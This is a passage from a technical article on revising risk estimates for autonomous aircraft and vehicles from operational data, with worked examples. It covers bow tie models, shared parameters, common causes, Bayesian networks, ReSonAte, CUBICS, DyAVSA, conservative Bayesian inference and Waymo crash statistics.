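| Ten demands, four failed | 1.90 | 1.14 | 3.36 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.10 |

With ten operations, the choice of what to count as a demand affects only how much the calculated risk rises. With a longer record, it can determine whether the risk rises or falls. In the earlier example of 1,000 taxi operations, perception failover fails on 20 of 50 demands, and the estimate for E2 stays at 0.05. If analysts count 50 demands on B4, the calculated overrun risk rises by about a third. If they count every taxi operation as a demand, it falls by more than four-fifths, although the barrier has become less reliable.

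### Comparing risk with the baseline and with the target

Denney and Pai define the risk ratio for an accident as its current estimated probability divided by the approved baseline. For events in general, they divide the current estimated probability by the event's safety target in the given scenario. A ratio of one therefore means that the probability equals the baseline under the first definition and the target under the second. These are the same only if the baseline equals the target.

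In the taxiing example, the baseline of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ exceeds both the overall target of 10⁻⁶ and the limit of 10⁻⁵ for the wet, dim context. Denney and Pai assume, for the sake of the example, that the residual risk grade of 4D is the approved baseline and meets the target.

| Stage | Ratio to the baseline | Ratio to the context's limit of 10⁻⁵ | Ratio to the overall target of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
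| Original safety case | 1 | 1.6 | 16 |
| After the update to E2 and B4 | 1.49 | 2.4 | 24 |
| After B5 falls to 0.96 | 15 | 24 | 240 |

The last column overstates the excess because it compares operations in one context with a target for all operations. Still, if a tenth of all taxi operations occur in this context, the baseline implies 1.6 overruns per million operations from these conditions alone, which is more than the target allows for all conditions combined. If these were real numbers, the engineers would have to resolve the conflict before the aircraft entered service, and a risk ratio near one would not be reassuring until they did.

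Comparing risk with the baseline cancels some errors. If emergency braking is three times as likely to fail as the safety case assumes, the old and new overrun probabilities are both a third of their true values, but their ratio is still correct. Denney and Pai therefore see relative measures as a step towards answering doubts about calculated probabilities for very rare events. But an error that affects only one path changes the ratio. If the path from E1 were ten times as probable as the inferred value, the published update would produce a ratio of 1.31 instead of 1.49.

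Changes in grade are a much weaker basis for comparison. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment, guidance from an international group of aviation authorities, ranks a drone operation's ground risk from 1 to 10 and adds a correction for each barrier. An operation ranked 7, with corrections of −2 and −1, ends at 4. Denney and colleagues object that these numbers only rank risks, so adding them makes no sense unless each step stands for a known change in probability.

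### What averages leave out

Denney and Pai's prototype software passes only the mean of each distribution through the risk model, though they plan to pass the uncertainty through as well.

The mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. Calculating with means alone therefore gives the exact average overrun probability, though not the spread around it, if the uncertain quantities are independent and each appears only once in any product.

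The mean of e₂q₄, the probability that markings are obscured and perception failover then fails, rises from 0.0125 before the ten operations to 0.0190 after them. Combining the two posterior distributions gives a 90% probability that the true value lies between about 0.010 and 0.032, and about a one-in-six chance that it is below the old mean. Reporting a ratio of 1.49 without this range suggests more certainty than ten operations can justify.

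Emergency braking could add far more uncertainty. If its failure probability of 0.004 came from one failure in 250 tests, that probability would have a Beta(1, 249) distribution, with a 90% range from about 0.0002 to 0.012. The standard deviation of the overrun probability along E2's path would then exceed its mean, even if r₂ were treated as known.

To keep the spread in the inputs, an analyst can draw a value for each quantity from its distribution, calculate the overrun probability with the bow tie formula, and repeat this thousands of times. The results form a distribution, from which the analyst can read a range or the chance that the risk exceeds the target.

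### Two barriers with the same unknown failure probability

Calculating risk from mean probabilities can be misleading when two barriers share a parameter. Suppose a path relies on two identical devices, and engineers estimate a single failure probability q for both from pooled tests. For a given q, the devices fail independently, so the probability that both fail is q². But q is uncertain, and if it is higher than expected, it is higher for both devices.

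The correct average is therefore the mean of q², not the square of the mean:

E[q²] = (mean of q)² + variance of q

Software that passes on only the mean of q leaves out the variance. The size of the resulting error depends on how uncertain q is relative to its mean.

| Distribution of q | Mean of q | Correct result ÷ result from means, two devices | Correct result ÷ result from means, three devices |
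|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(8, 24) | 0.25 | 1.09 | 1.28 |
| Beta(0.5, 49.5) | 0.01 | 2.94 | 14.1 |

For a barrier with 8 failures in 32 tests, the correct probability that two such devices both fail is only 9% higher than the square of the mean. If an analyst starts from the Jeffreys prior and observes 49 successes and no failures, the correct probability is nearly three times the square of the mean for two devices and 14 times the cube of the mean for three. Multiplying the means therefore underestimates the risk most for highly reliable barriers with short test records, which are the ones that engineers tend to duplicate.

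In a simulation, the analyst can avoid this mistake by drawing one value of q in each round and using it for every device that shares the parameter. Drawing a separate value for each device would repeat the mistake, and running more rounds would not correct it.

### Common causes and shared controls

A shared parameter concerns what engineers know about the barriers, whereas a common cause is a physical event that disables several barriers in the same operation. Engineers could know each barrier's integrity perfectly and still not discover a common cause.

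The calculated risk of an accident can depend heavily on the assumption that barriers fail independently. One bow tie from the NASA drone trial contains five barriers against a midair collision. Denney and colleagues estimate their integrities to the nearest order of magnitude: 0.99 each for ground-based surveillance and avoidance manoeuvres, 0.5 for emergency procedures, 0.999 for an independent flight abort, and 0.9 for piloting actions. If the barriers fail independently, the probability that all five fail is the product of their failure probabilities, 5 × 10⁻⁹, which means they cut the risk by a factor of 200 million. If a single fault disabled all five on one occasion in 100,000, the true probability would be at least 2,000 times higher.

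A less dramatic fault could matter in the taxiing example. Suppose perception failover and emergency braking both rely on one position sensor, and a sensor fault disables both barriers in one operation in 1,000, in addition to their other failures. On E2's path, with the inferred baseline values, this adds

0.05 × 0.3 × 0.001 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵

to the overrun probability, which nearly doubles from 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.1 × 10⁻⁵. Separate counts for each barrier would hardly expose the problem. B4's failure probability would move from 0.25 to about 0.251, and B5's from 0.004 to about 0.005. If the same log entry recorded both barriers, analysts could also count how often they failed together.

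Clothier, Denney and Pai (2017), in *Making a Risk Informed Safety Case for Small Unmanned Aircraft System Operations*, treat independence as a claim that a safety case has to argue for. They list independence and common causes among the matters to address for every barrier. In one of their examples, engineers argue that a drone can tolerate battery failures because it has redundant systems. This argument holds only if those systems fail independently, which Clothier and colleagues mark as an assumption. That assumption deserves its own evidence before anyone multiplies the failure probabilities.

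Barriers can also overlap because they use the same controls. Ground-based surveillance appears twice on the drone path, with a different control each time. AdvoCATE, the software that Denney and Pai use to build safety cases, detects the repetition and adjusts the calculation. Without that adjustment, the calculation would count the surveillance barrier's risk reduction twice, and the product would fall to 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

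AdvoCATE also warns users when the same control appears more than once on a path and, as Denney and colleagues explain, when a path continues to rely on a barrier after some of its controls have failed. These checks find only overlaps that engineers have recorded in the model, so they would miss a power cable shared by two differently named controls unless someone had entered the connection. In 2023, Denney and colleagues still listed dependencies between barriers and controls as a planned extension of the safety model.

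### Bayesian networks

Bayesian networks can represent such dependencies. Each node stands for an uncertain quantity, such as an event or the state of a barrier, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node has a table that gives the node's probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. Denney and colleagues show how to convert a bow tie into such a network and list a relaxed independence assumption among the benefits.

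Heavy rain, for example, could obscure the markings, slow perception failover and lengthen the braking distance. The numbers below are invented, but their averages match the baseline values for E2, B4 and B5.

| Probability | Heavy rain (10% of operations) | Other conditions (90%) | Average over all operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markings obscured | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Perception failover would fail | 0.50 | 0.222 | 0.25 |
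| Emergency braking would fail | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

Multiplying the three averages gives 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ for this part of the path. A network with a node for rain multiplies the three probabilities within each column, then takes the weighted average of the products. This gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, more than four times as much. Almost all of that risk comes from the tenth of operations that take place in rain, when all three probabilities are high.

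Careful counting of demands can give the same result without a network. Because obscured markings occur mostly in the rain, perception failover would fail on 40% of its actual demands rather than 25%. Emergency braking would fail on about 1.1% of the occasions when failover had failed. The product 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.011 gives the correct 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, as the chain rule requires. Tests spread evenly over all operations would not reveal this connection, so a barrier's integrity estimated from a test campaign can be safely multiplied only if the tests reproduced the conditions in which the barrier is needed.

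A network can also be used to work back from an outcome to its likely cause. With the inferred values for the taxiing example, if an aircraft has exceeded its offset, the probability that obscured markings led to it is about 94%. If the log shows that the markings were clear, the controller becomes the probable cause.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, build a network for an object detector in a car that parks itself. They start with the hazard of hitting a pedestrian hidden by other objects, use a fault tree to trace the combinations of events that could cause the collision, and attach measurable conditions to those events. The car's speed is a condition for detecting the object, for braking and for the collision itself, so it would be hard to defend treating these events as independent.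 During operation, the network uses the current conditions to estimate the probability that the detector will behave correctly, along with a variance. The variance keeps some of the spread that a calculation from means discards, but the output describes one component and is not the probability of an accident.

The drawback of a network is that it needs a lot of data. A barrier that depends on five yes-or-no conditions has a table with 32 rows, each of which needs its own estimate. In the taxiing example, emergency braking is needed only about four times in 1,000 operations, so for a long time most rows of its table would have to be estimated from tests, simulation or judgement.

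### ReSonAte: recalculating a bow tie during operation

In *ReSonAte*, Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues calculate risk from a bow tie while the system is operating. Their main example is a simulated car that might hit a pedestrian or another vehicle. Both threats lead to the same top event, in which the car approaches an obstruction too fast. The neural network that steers the car is the prevention barrier on each path, and automatic emergency braking is the recovery barrier.

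The threats in ReSonAte have rates per minute instead of probabilities per operation. To find the rate of the top event, the software multiplies each threat's rate by the failure probability of its barrier and adds the results. It subtracts no overlap, because two occurrences in the same minute count as two. It then converts the collision rate λ into the probability of at least one collision within time t, 1 − exp(−λt).

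Each barrier's success probability depends on the current state of the car and its surroundings. Emergency braking, for example, succeeds with a probability of 0.833 in the lightest rain and 0.056 in the heaviest, and it never succeeds if the radar has failed. For the same rate of top events, collisions are therefore more than five times as frequent in the heaviest rain as in the lightest.

Hartsell and colleagues estimated these probabilities in simulation, isolating one threat at a time. For conditions with distinct categories, they added one failure and one success to the counts, which is equivalent to starting from a flat beta prior. For the prevention barrier against vehicles, they ran 300 simulated scenarios and considered seven state variables, including blur and blockage in each of three cameras. They estimated each variable's effect separately and then combined the effects, assuming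 that the variables were independent given whether the barrier succeeded. This requires much less data, but it could miss a combination of faults that is worse than their separate effects suggest.

The validation covered 608 simulated drives, averaging 0.829 collisions a minute. Collisions were common enough to compare calculated and observed rates directly. An operator of real aircraft could not do this for overruns, which are too rare. The changing estimates fitted the collisions better than a constant rate did, with a log-likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7, even though Hartsell and colleagues had set the constant to the observed average, which was known only after the drives.

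The estimates were too high in the most dangerous conditions. For each additional collision that ReSonAte predicted, observed collisions rose by 0.85 among drives with an estimated rate of up to one collision a minute, but by only 0.52 across all drives. The estimates therefore ranked the drives fairly well but were less reliable as absolute rates.

Like the simpler bow tie formula, ReSonAte assumes that barriers fail independently. Hartsell and colleagues assume that barriers share no failure modes once the current state is known. This is weaker than assuming independence over all operations, because the state already includes rain, camera faults and other shared influences that the system can observe. An unobserved common cause of barrier failures would still make the risk estimates too low.

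The general formula used by Hartsell and colleagues can also give the wrong risk when the state is uncertain. It averages the rate of the top event over the possible states, averages the failure probability of the recovery barriers separately, and multiplies the two. In the rain example this would give 0.020 × 0.004, or 8.0 × 10⁻⁵, instead of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, because it doesn't account for braking being worst when the top event is most likely. The error disappears when the state is known, which Hartsell and colleagues assume for the environment in their experiments.

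The risk calculation itself takes 0.3 milliseconds, so ReSonAte can repeat it each time the neural network processes new camera images. In a second simulation, an underwater vehicle's estimated chance of collision rose to 0.25 after a thruster lost power, then fell to 0.15 after the vehicle redistributed the work among its other thrusters.

These updates change which state ReSonAte looks up, but not the probabilities stored for each state. Hartsell and colleagues leave revising those probabilities from operational data to future work. Denney and Pai revise the stored probabilities between missions but don't track the state from moment to moment. An operator could combine the two methods by using the fleet's counts to correct the tables that the vehicle uses while it moves. Each table entry would then need counts from its own conditions, or a good reason to use counts from other conditions.

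## When may counts from different conditions be added together?

Suppose perception failover faces 1,000 demands, 900 in dry daylight and 100 on rainy nights. It fails 18 times in daylight and 20 times on rainy nights. The pooled failure rate is 3.8%, which would satisfy a limit of 5%. But the rate is 2% in daylight and 20% on rainy nights, which is four times the limit.

In winter, rainy nights account for 40% of the demands, and the overall failure rate rises to 9.2% even though the barrier has not changed. The overall rate can also fall while the barrier gets worse. If the two failure rates rise to 3% and 25% while rainy nights shrink to 3% of demands, the overall rate drops slightly below its original value, to 3.7%. An operator who tracked only the overall rate would investigate the unchanged barrier in the first case and miss the deterioration in the second.

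### Joining the rates

The law of total probability combines the separate rates. If condition i supplies a share wᵢ of the demands, and the barrier fails there with probability pᵢ, then

Pr(failure) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

where the shares add up to one. In the example, 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.038. Adding the raw counts gives the same answer, because it weights each condition by its share of the record. Pooling is therefore harmless if the failure probability is the same in every condition. It also gives the right overall rate if the future mix of conditions matches the recorded one, though it still hides the bad conditions. Test campaigns rarely have the same mix as operation, because engineers choose the test conditions deliberately.

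For a barrier, each condition's weight is its share of demands rather than operations. In the earlier heavy-rain example, a tenth of taxi operations took place in rain, but they produced nearly two-thirds of the demands on perception failover. For an accident, each condition's weight is its share of operations, and the analyst should work through the bow tie within each condition before averaging the results, as in that example.

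Denney and Pai calculate the overrun risk within a single operating context. They distinguish generic indicators, which cover all relevant contexts, from scenario-specific ones, but leave combining the revised risks across contexts to future work.

### Subjective Logic

Herd and colleagues take this step for individual machine-learning components. Their method, CUBICS, expresses its estimates in Subjective Logic, a way of calculating with probabilities that tracks how much evidence supports them.

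An opinion about a claim divides one unit among belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. A fourth number, the base rate a, is the probability that the assessor would give the claim without any evidence. With r successes and s failures,

b = r/N, d = s/N, u = W/N

where W is the weight of the prior, normally 2 for a claim with two possible outcomes, and N is the total of the successes, the failures and W. The expected probability of success is b + au. This is the mean of a beta distribution with parameters r + aW and s + (1 − a)W. With W = 2 and a = 0.5, the prior is the flat Beta(1, 1), so the opinion and the ordinary Bayesian update contain the same information in different forms.

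With no observations, u is 1. After 22 observations, u is 2/24, or 0.083, whether the component succeeded in all of them or in half. So u depends only on the amount of evidence, whereas the variance of a beta distribution also depends on the success rate. Herd and Heinemann's penalty for violations applies to opinions of the same kind.

### How CUBICS divides the operating environment

Engineers first choose context dimensions, such as rain, wind and time of day. If each of these three has two values, there are eight combinations, which Herd and colleagues call situations. They assume that the component's failure probability is roughly constant within each situation, which is a weaker assumption than that it is constant across all conditions.

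CUBICS keeps a separate opinion for each situation about whether the component will behave correctly. It also keeps an opinion about how often each value of a context dimension occurs. If a dimension has more than two values, CUBICS replaces the beta distribution with the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta to more than two shares that add up to one.

CUBICS estimates how often a whole situation occurs by multiplying the opinions for its separate dimensions, which treats the dimensions as independent. If it rains 20% of the time and the wind is strong 20% of the time, the product gives 4% for rain and strong wind together. If they always occurred together, the true share would be 20%. Counting the combinations directly would avoid this error.

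Sometimes a vehicle can't determine which situation it is in. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.8 to one situation and 0.2 to another, and the component then fails. CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the first situation's count and 0.2 to the second's. It divides successes in the same way.

This rule ignores that a failure is itself evidence about the situation. If the component fails 2% of the time in the first situation and 20% of the time in the second, Bayes' rule gives a 71% probability that the failure happened in the second. CUBICS assigns only 20% of the failure to the second situation, which makes the harder situation look safer than it is. If every observation were ambiguous in this way, both estimates would settle at the pooled rate of 5.6%. Fractional sharing therefore works well only when the vehicle usually identifies its situation with near certainty.

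Finally, CUBICS combines the estimates for the different situations, weighting each by how often that situation is thought to occur. The expected value follows the total-probability formula, and the combined estimate has its own uncertainty. Herd and colleagues call this estimate the component's overall risk contribution, but it is a rate of correct behaviour, not the probability of an accident, because missing a pedestrian close to the car counts the same as missing one who is far away and mostly hidden.

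### The synthetic and BDD100K experiments

Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles of a perception function in eight situations, each with a known failure rate. CUBICS started with almost no prior information. By the end, its estimates had converged towards the true rates, with wider distributions for the rarer situations. The experiment confirms that the arithmetic works when the assumptions hold. It did not test fractional sharing, because the simulated component's situation was always known.

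For the second experiment, they trained an object detector, YOLOv12-Large, on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 annotated driving images. They then counted how many of the people in the 10,000 validation images the detector found.

| Conditions | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
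| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

The pooled rate fits clear days well but is too high for fog at dawn or dusk. Only 22 people appeared in those conditions, but the beta distribution still gives a 90% range of about 0.12 to 0.40 for the detection probability, far below the pooled rate. That is enough to treat fog as a weakness, provided the detections were reasonably independent. If most of the 22 people stood in the same few images, the range should be wider.

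The overall estimate that CUBICS assembled from the separate situations was also 0.653, because weighting each rate by its share of the same observations reproduces the pooled rate. However, the reported uncertainty for people was 21 times as high as for the pooled estimate, and the increase ranged from 15 to 25 times across the four object classes reported. For people, the higher uncertainty corresponds to about 1,150 observations instead of 24,650.

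Herd and colleagues think the larger uncertainty correctly reflects what the data support, but much of it probably comes from dividing the counts by situation. Each situation starts with its own prior weight of 2, so averaging u over 20 situations with many observations each gives about 20 times the pooled value. An ordinary Bayesian calculation that learned both each situation's share and its detection rate from these counts would give the overall rate about the same variance as pooling. It is reasonable to be less certain about a new road network, where the mix of situations may differ, but the factor of 21 does not measure that difference.

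The separate estimates are therefore more useful, because an engineer can see from them which situations need a better detector and which need more test images. The engineer can also forbid driving in fog until the evidence improves.

### Evidence filed under the wrong situation

Herd and colleagues also tested the effect of mistakes by a context classifier by moving up to half of the clear-day evidence into one of two harder situations, snowy nights or foggy dawns. The results for snowy nights, which already had plenty of data, changed moderately. The results for foggy dawns changed visibly even when they moved only a little evidence.

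With the published counts, the estimate for the sparsely observed situation is sensitive to even a small transfer of evidence. Moving 1% of the clear-day evidence to the foggy-dawn record adds about 28 people found and 15 missed. This raises the estimated detection rate at foggy dawn from 0.25 to 0.51 and lowers u from 0.083 to 0.030. Moving 10% raises the estimate to 0.63, which almost hides the weakness in foggy-dawn detection.

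Herd and colleagues conclude that misclassification mainly reduces the benefit of separate estimates and does not lead to overconfidence. That seems too optimistic for rare conditions, because in the calculation above the estimate becomes both too high and too certain. Clear days are so much more common than foggy ones that a classifier that is right 99% of the time on clear days can still put enough clear-day images under fog to make the fog record unreliable. An operator should have someone check a sample of the images filed under a rare condition before relying on a good figure for it.

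### DyAVSA: one vehicle's mix and the whole fleet's rates

CUBICS estimates how well a component performs. Popov's DyAVSA (dynamic safety assessment of autonomous vehicles) applies a similar division to accidents per mile. Its main innovation is estimating the mix of conditions from one vehicle and the accident probabilities from the whole fleet.

The update uses one Dirichlet distribution for the shares of miles in all conditions, because a higher share for one condition means lower shares for the others. Each mile adds one to the parameter for its condition, whether or not an accident happens. Each condition also has its own beta distribution for the accident probability, and only miles and accidents in that condition change it. The method then combines the shares and accident probabilities in a weighted sum, allowing for the uncertainty in both.

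Popov found no accident database from the United States, the United Kingdom or Germany with enough detail to test the method, so his examples are invented. In them, five vehicles each drive 100 miles in an environment with five conditions. The prior for the worst condition is Beta(2, 299), where the first parameter counts accidents, and the prior share of miles in that condition is 10%. Averaged over all five conditions, the prior accident rate is 2.3 per 1,000 miles, which Popov set high to make changes easy to see.

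The table gives the average rates that follow from his priors and counts, first when no vehicle has an accident and then when vehicle 3 has two, one of them in the worst condition.

| Accidents per 1,000 miles | Updated share of miles in worst condition | No accidents, own data | No accidents, fleet data | Two accidents, own data | Two accidents, fleet data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 | 8.5% | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
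| Vehicle 3 | 27.5% | 3.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Fleet average | 22.8% | – | 2.5 | – | 3.2 |

Vehicle 3's estimated accident rate rises after 100 miles without an accident. The accident-free miles lower the estimate for each of the five conditions, but vehicle 3 drove 45 of those miles in the worst condition. The new mix of conditions alone would have raised the overall estimate from 2.3 to 3.3 accidents per 1,000 miles, and the accident-free driving brings it back only to 3.0. With a single beta distribution for all miles, the estimate could only have fallen. *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) makes this its central objection to pooled estimates.

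The fleet's data help because each condition can be estimated better from 500 miles than from 100. The estimate for vehicle 1 can also take into account accidents that other vehicles had. But the fleet average is a poor estimate for vehicle 1 or vehicle 3 individually. After the two accidents, the average is 3.2, while the figure is 2.2 for vehicle 1 and 3.4 for vehicle 3. Popov suggests that, instead of recalling every vehicle, a manufacturer could warn only the owners whose driving patterns mean the safety claim no longer holds.

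All this assumes that vehicles of the same type have the same accident probability in the same condition. A vehicle with a misaligned camera or older software would break that assumption, and the fleet's good record would not show its higher accident probability.

The estimate of the mix also changes quickly. Its prior has the weight of only 100 miles, so one week's driving counts as much as everything the manufacturer knew before. Successive miles also tend to share the same weather, yet a 45-mile trip through a storm would count as 45 independent signs that storms are common. Popov acknowledges that successive miles may not be independent and proposes models that follow a vehicle from one condition to the next.

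Another assumption is that the uncertain accident probabilities in different conditions are independent, so an accident in rain doesn't change the estimate for snow. But a planning fault could cause accidents in both. Popov examines the effect of dependence using a copula, a function that links several distributions without changing any of them individually. With a correlation of 0.9 between conditions, his prior for the overall accident probability has the same mean as under independence but about four times the variance. If a safety claim depends on the chance that the risk exceeds a limit, ignoring this correlation could make the claim too optimistic.

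Separating rates from the mix of conditions also lets a manufacturer planning to enter a new region combine its existing rates with the mix expected there. This works only for conditions the fleet has already operated in, so data from a mild climate would provide no information about polar winters.

### Failures without a recorded type

Pooling counts can remove the type of failure as well as the conditions. A safety monitor that decides whether a vehicle should brake can fail by intervening when there is no need (a false positive) or by not intervening when there is danger (a false negative). *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines how much it matters if the log records a failure but not its type.

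They model only this omission. Their calculations assume that the number of failures and any recorded types are correct. They leave out mislabelled events, uncertain counts and missing details about operating conditions, so their results do not measure the effect of recording fog as clear weather.

The assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor fails in at most 1.09 of every 10 billion decisions, and wants to reach 95% confidence in a slightly looser limit. The analysis uses conservative Bayesian inference, which adopts the least favourable prior consistent with what the assessor can justify. If the monitor never fails, the missing labels make no difference because there are no failures to label.

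The difference appears after one failure. Suppose the monitor made about 900 billion correct decisions before it. If the type is unknown, the assessor needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. If the type is known, and the assessor can justify claiming only that each type has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵, the assessor needs about 10 trillion, a thousand times as many. At ten decisions a second, 10,000 vehicles in constant use would take a little over a day to make 10 billion decisions and about three years to make 10 trillion.

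Knowing a failure's type can reduce confidence in the monitor. Suppose the failure was a false positive. The assessor's evidence leaves open the possibility that a good monitor almost never produces false positives and that its rare failures are nearly all false negatives. If so, a false positive is about 100,000 times as probable from an unacceptable monitor as from a good one. An unlabelled failure is less than 1% more probable from the unacceptable monitor, because a good monitor could have produced it as a false negative.

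The gap is calculated from the least favourable prior, and other priors would make it smaller. The exact minimum for each type matters less, since raising it from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² would reduce the requirement by only about 60%. But removing the minimum has a drastic effect, because a good monitor might then be incapable of false positives. A single false positive would reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of later successes could restore it.

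For logs that lack the labels, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating confidence for every possible combination of failure types and taking the lowest value. Two unlabelled failures, for example, could be two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each. The lowest value is a safe lower limit on confidence, but it can be zero. In that case, the operator would do better to recover the types from stored sensor data.

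Salako and Muhammad use the same reasoning to answer one of Popov's criticisms. In *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 talk, Popov reports that pooled conservative inference gave slightly more optimistic results than his division by condition when no accidents occurred. They reply that the method is conservative only for the evidence and model it is given, so even the least favourable prior for a single pooled rate can't make up for operating conditions that the model omits. Both sides therefore have reason to include the conditions in the model.

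### The cost of finer division

Dividing the record more finely makes a constant failure probability within each part more plausible, but it leaves fewer counts in each part. Three context dimensions with two values each give eight situations, and ten such dimensions give 1,024. If 50,000 demands were spread evenly across those 1,024 situations, each would have fewer than 50. Real traffic is far from even, so some would have even fewer.

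Counting each condition separately greatly increases the number of operations needed. In the taxiing example, emergency braking faces about four demands in 1,000 taxi operations. Starting from a flat prior, about 300 demands without a failure are needed for a 95% probability that it fails on less than 1% of demands. That takes 75,000 operations if demands from all conditions are counted together, and 600,000 if each of eight equally common situations needs its own 300. For a situation that supplies 1% of the demands, it takes 7.5 million.

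The boundaries also become somewhat arbitrary. Salako and Muhammad illustrate their method with decisions made by one version of the software on city streets in dry daylight, at junctions with traffic lights, at speeds between 10 and 15 metres a second. In their sample log, when a car briefly speeds up from 14.9 to 15.1 metres a second, its records switch to a different set and then back. The car's failure probability is unlikely to jump at 15 metres a second.

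A division is worth keeping if the failure rates differ enough to affect a decision and the log identifies the conditions reliably. In the BDD100K results, the detection rate is seven percentage points lower on rainy nights than on clear days. If the detections were independent, chance alone would rarely produce such a gap with 375 people in the smaller group. Two speed bands with similar rates could be merged with little loss. No division covers a condition that nobody thought to define, and the weighted average does not show that it is missing.

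Herd and colleagues suggest hierarchical models as a compromise. These treat the rates in different situations as related, so the estimate for a situation with little data also uses data from the others. If the prior for foggy dawns had the weight of 20 observations at the pooled detection rate, the estimate would rise from 0.25 to 0.43. The higher figure is better only if fog affects the detector much as other conditions do, and engineers would need evidence for that beyond the data on those 22 people.

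## What can be claimed about accidents too rare to have been counted?

To claim with 95% confidence that overruns happen less than once in a million taxi operations, an operator needs about three million operations without one. At a true rate of exactly one in a million, the chance of no overrun in n operations is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is just under three million. A fleet performing 1,000 taxi operations a day would take more than eight years to reach that number. A single overrun in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million operations. The calculation assumes that the aircraft, its software and its surroundings stay the same throughout.

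### What 271 million driverless miles can support

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this arithmetic to cars. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) recount in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Showing that the cars do 20% better, if some deaths occur during the driving, would take about five billion miles. When Zhao and colleagues wrote, Waymo had driven a little over 20 million miles.

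By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel. The table gives crash counts calculated from the differences and percentages that the company publishes.

| Outcome of the crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
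| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The evidence on injuries is strong. Even for serious crashes, the 95% range for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%, allowing only for chance and assuming the human benchmark is right. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles.

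Results for single cities need more care. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta. At the human rate, Los Angeles would have had about ten such crashes and Atlanta about two. A fleet no safer than human drivers would therefore have had a 15% chance of having no serious crashes in Atlanta.

The record supports much weaker claims about deaths. Waymo's main comparison puts deaths and serious injuries in one category, so the number of fatal crashes could be anywhere from zero to three. With none, the 95% upper limit on the fatal crash rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, and with three it would be 2.9. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate for human drivers at 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. So even a record without deaths would barely show that the cars match the national average. That average is also a poor benchmark, because it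 includes rural roads and freeways, whereas Waymo's cars keep to pre-mapped urban roads, according to Quartz (2026).

The 95% fall in serious crashes would imply the same fall in deaths if the same share of serious crashes were fatal for Waymo as for human drivers. A software fault that caused few crashes, most of them at high speed, would make that share higher for Waymo.

### One clean record, two priors

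A Bayesian estimate does not escape this shortage of data. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe assessors who all expect a protection system to fail once in 10,000 demands. One has the prior Beta(2, 20000), where the first parameter counts failures, and is 60% confident that the true failure probability is no worse than that. Another has Beta(0.1, 1000) and is 83% confident. Neither prior looks unreasonable, and the ordinary beta update gives these results:

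| Expected failures per million demands | Beta(2, 20000) | Beta(0.1, 1000) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| After 10,000 demands, no failures | 67 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| After 200,000 demands, no failures | 9.1 | 0.5 | 18 |
| After 200,000 demands, 10 failures | 55 | 50 | 1.1 |

As the record without failures grows, the two assessors' estimates move further apart, until they differ by a factor of 20. That is the ratio of the first parameters of their priors, which only failures increase. Ten failures bring the estimates almost into agreement. Because failures reduce the influence of the prior more than operations do, the choice of prior still matters for a very rare accident, which has hardly any failures on record.

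### Conservative Bayesian inference, step by step

Conservative Bayesian inference requires less than a full prior from the assessor. In Zhao and colleagues' version for deaths per mile, the assessor states two things. The first is a confidence θ that the death rate is at or below an engineering goal ε. This confidence might be based on simulation and on verification of the car's backup systems. The second is a lower bound on the death rate of any car, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. The bound is above zero because tyres burst even on a perfectly driven car.

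Infinitely many priors are consistent with these two statements. Each puts a probability of θ between the floor and the goal and the remaining 1 − θ above the goal, but they differ in how they spread it within those ranges.

The method searches this set for the prior that gives the least posterior confidence in the claim, which is that the death rate is no higher than some bound p. After n miles without a death, the worst prior has just two points. It puts all of θ at ε, because that is the rate within the good range that makes a clean record least probable. It puts the rest only just above p, because that is the rate violating the claim that makes a clean record most probable. Bayes' rule then gives the lowest confidence that the assessor's statements allow:

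θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

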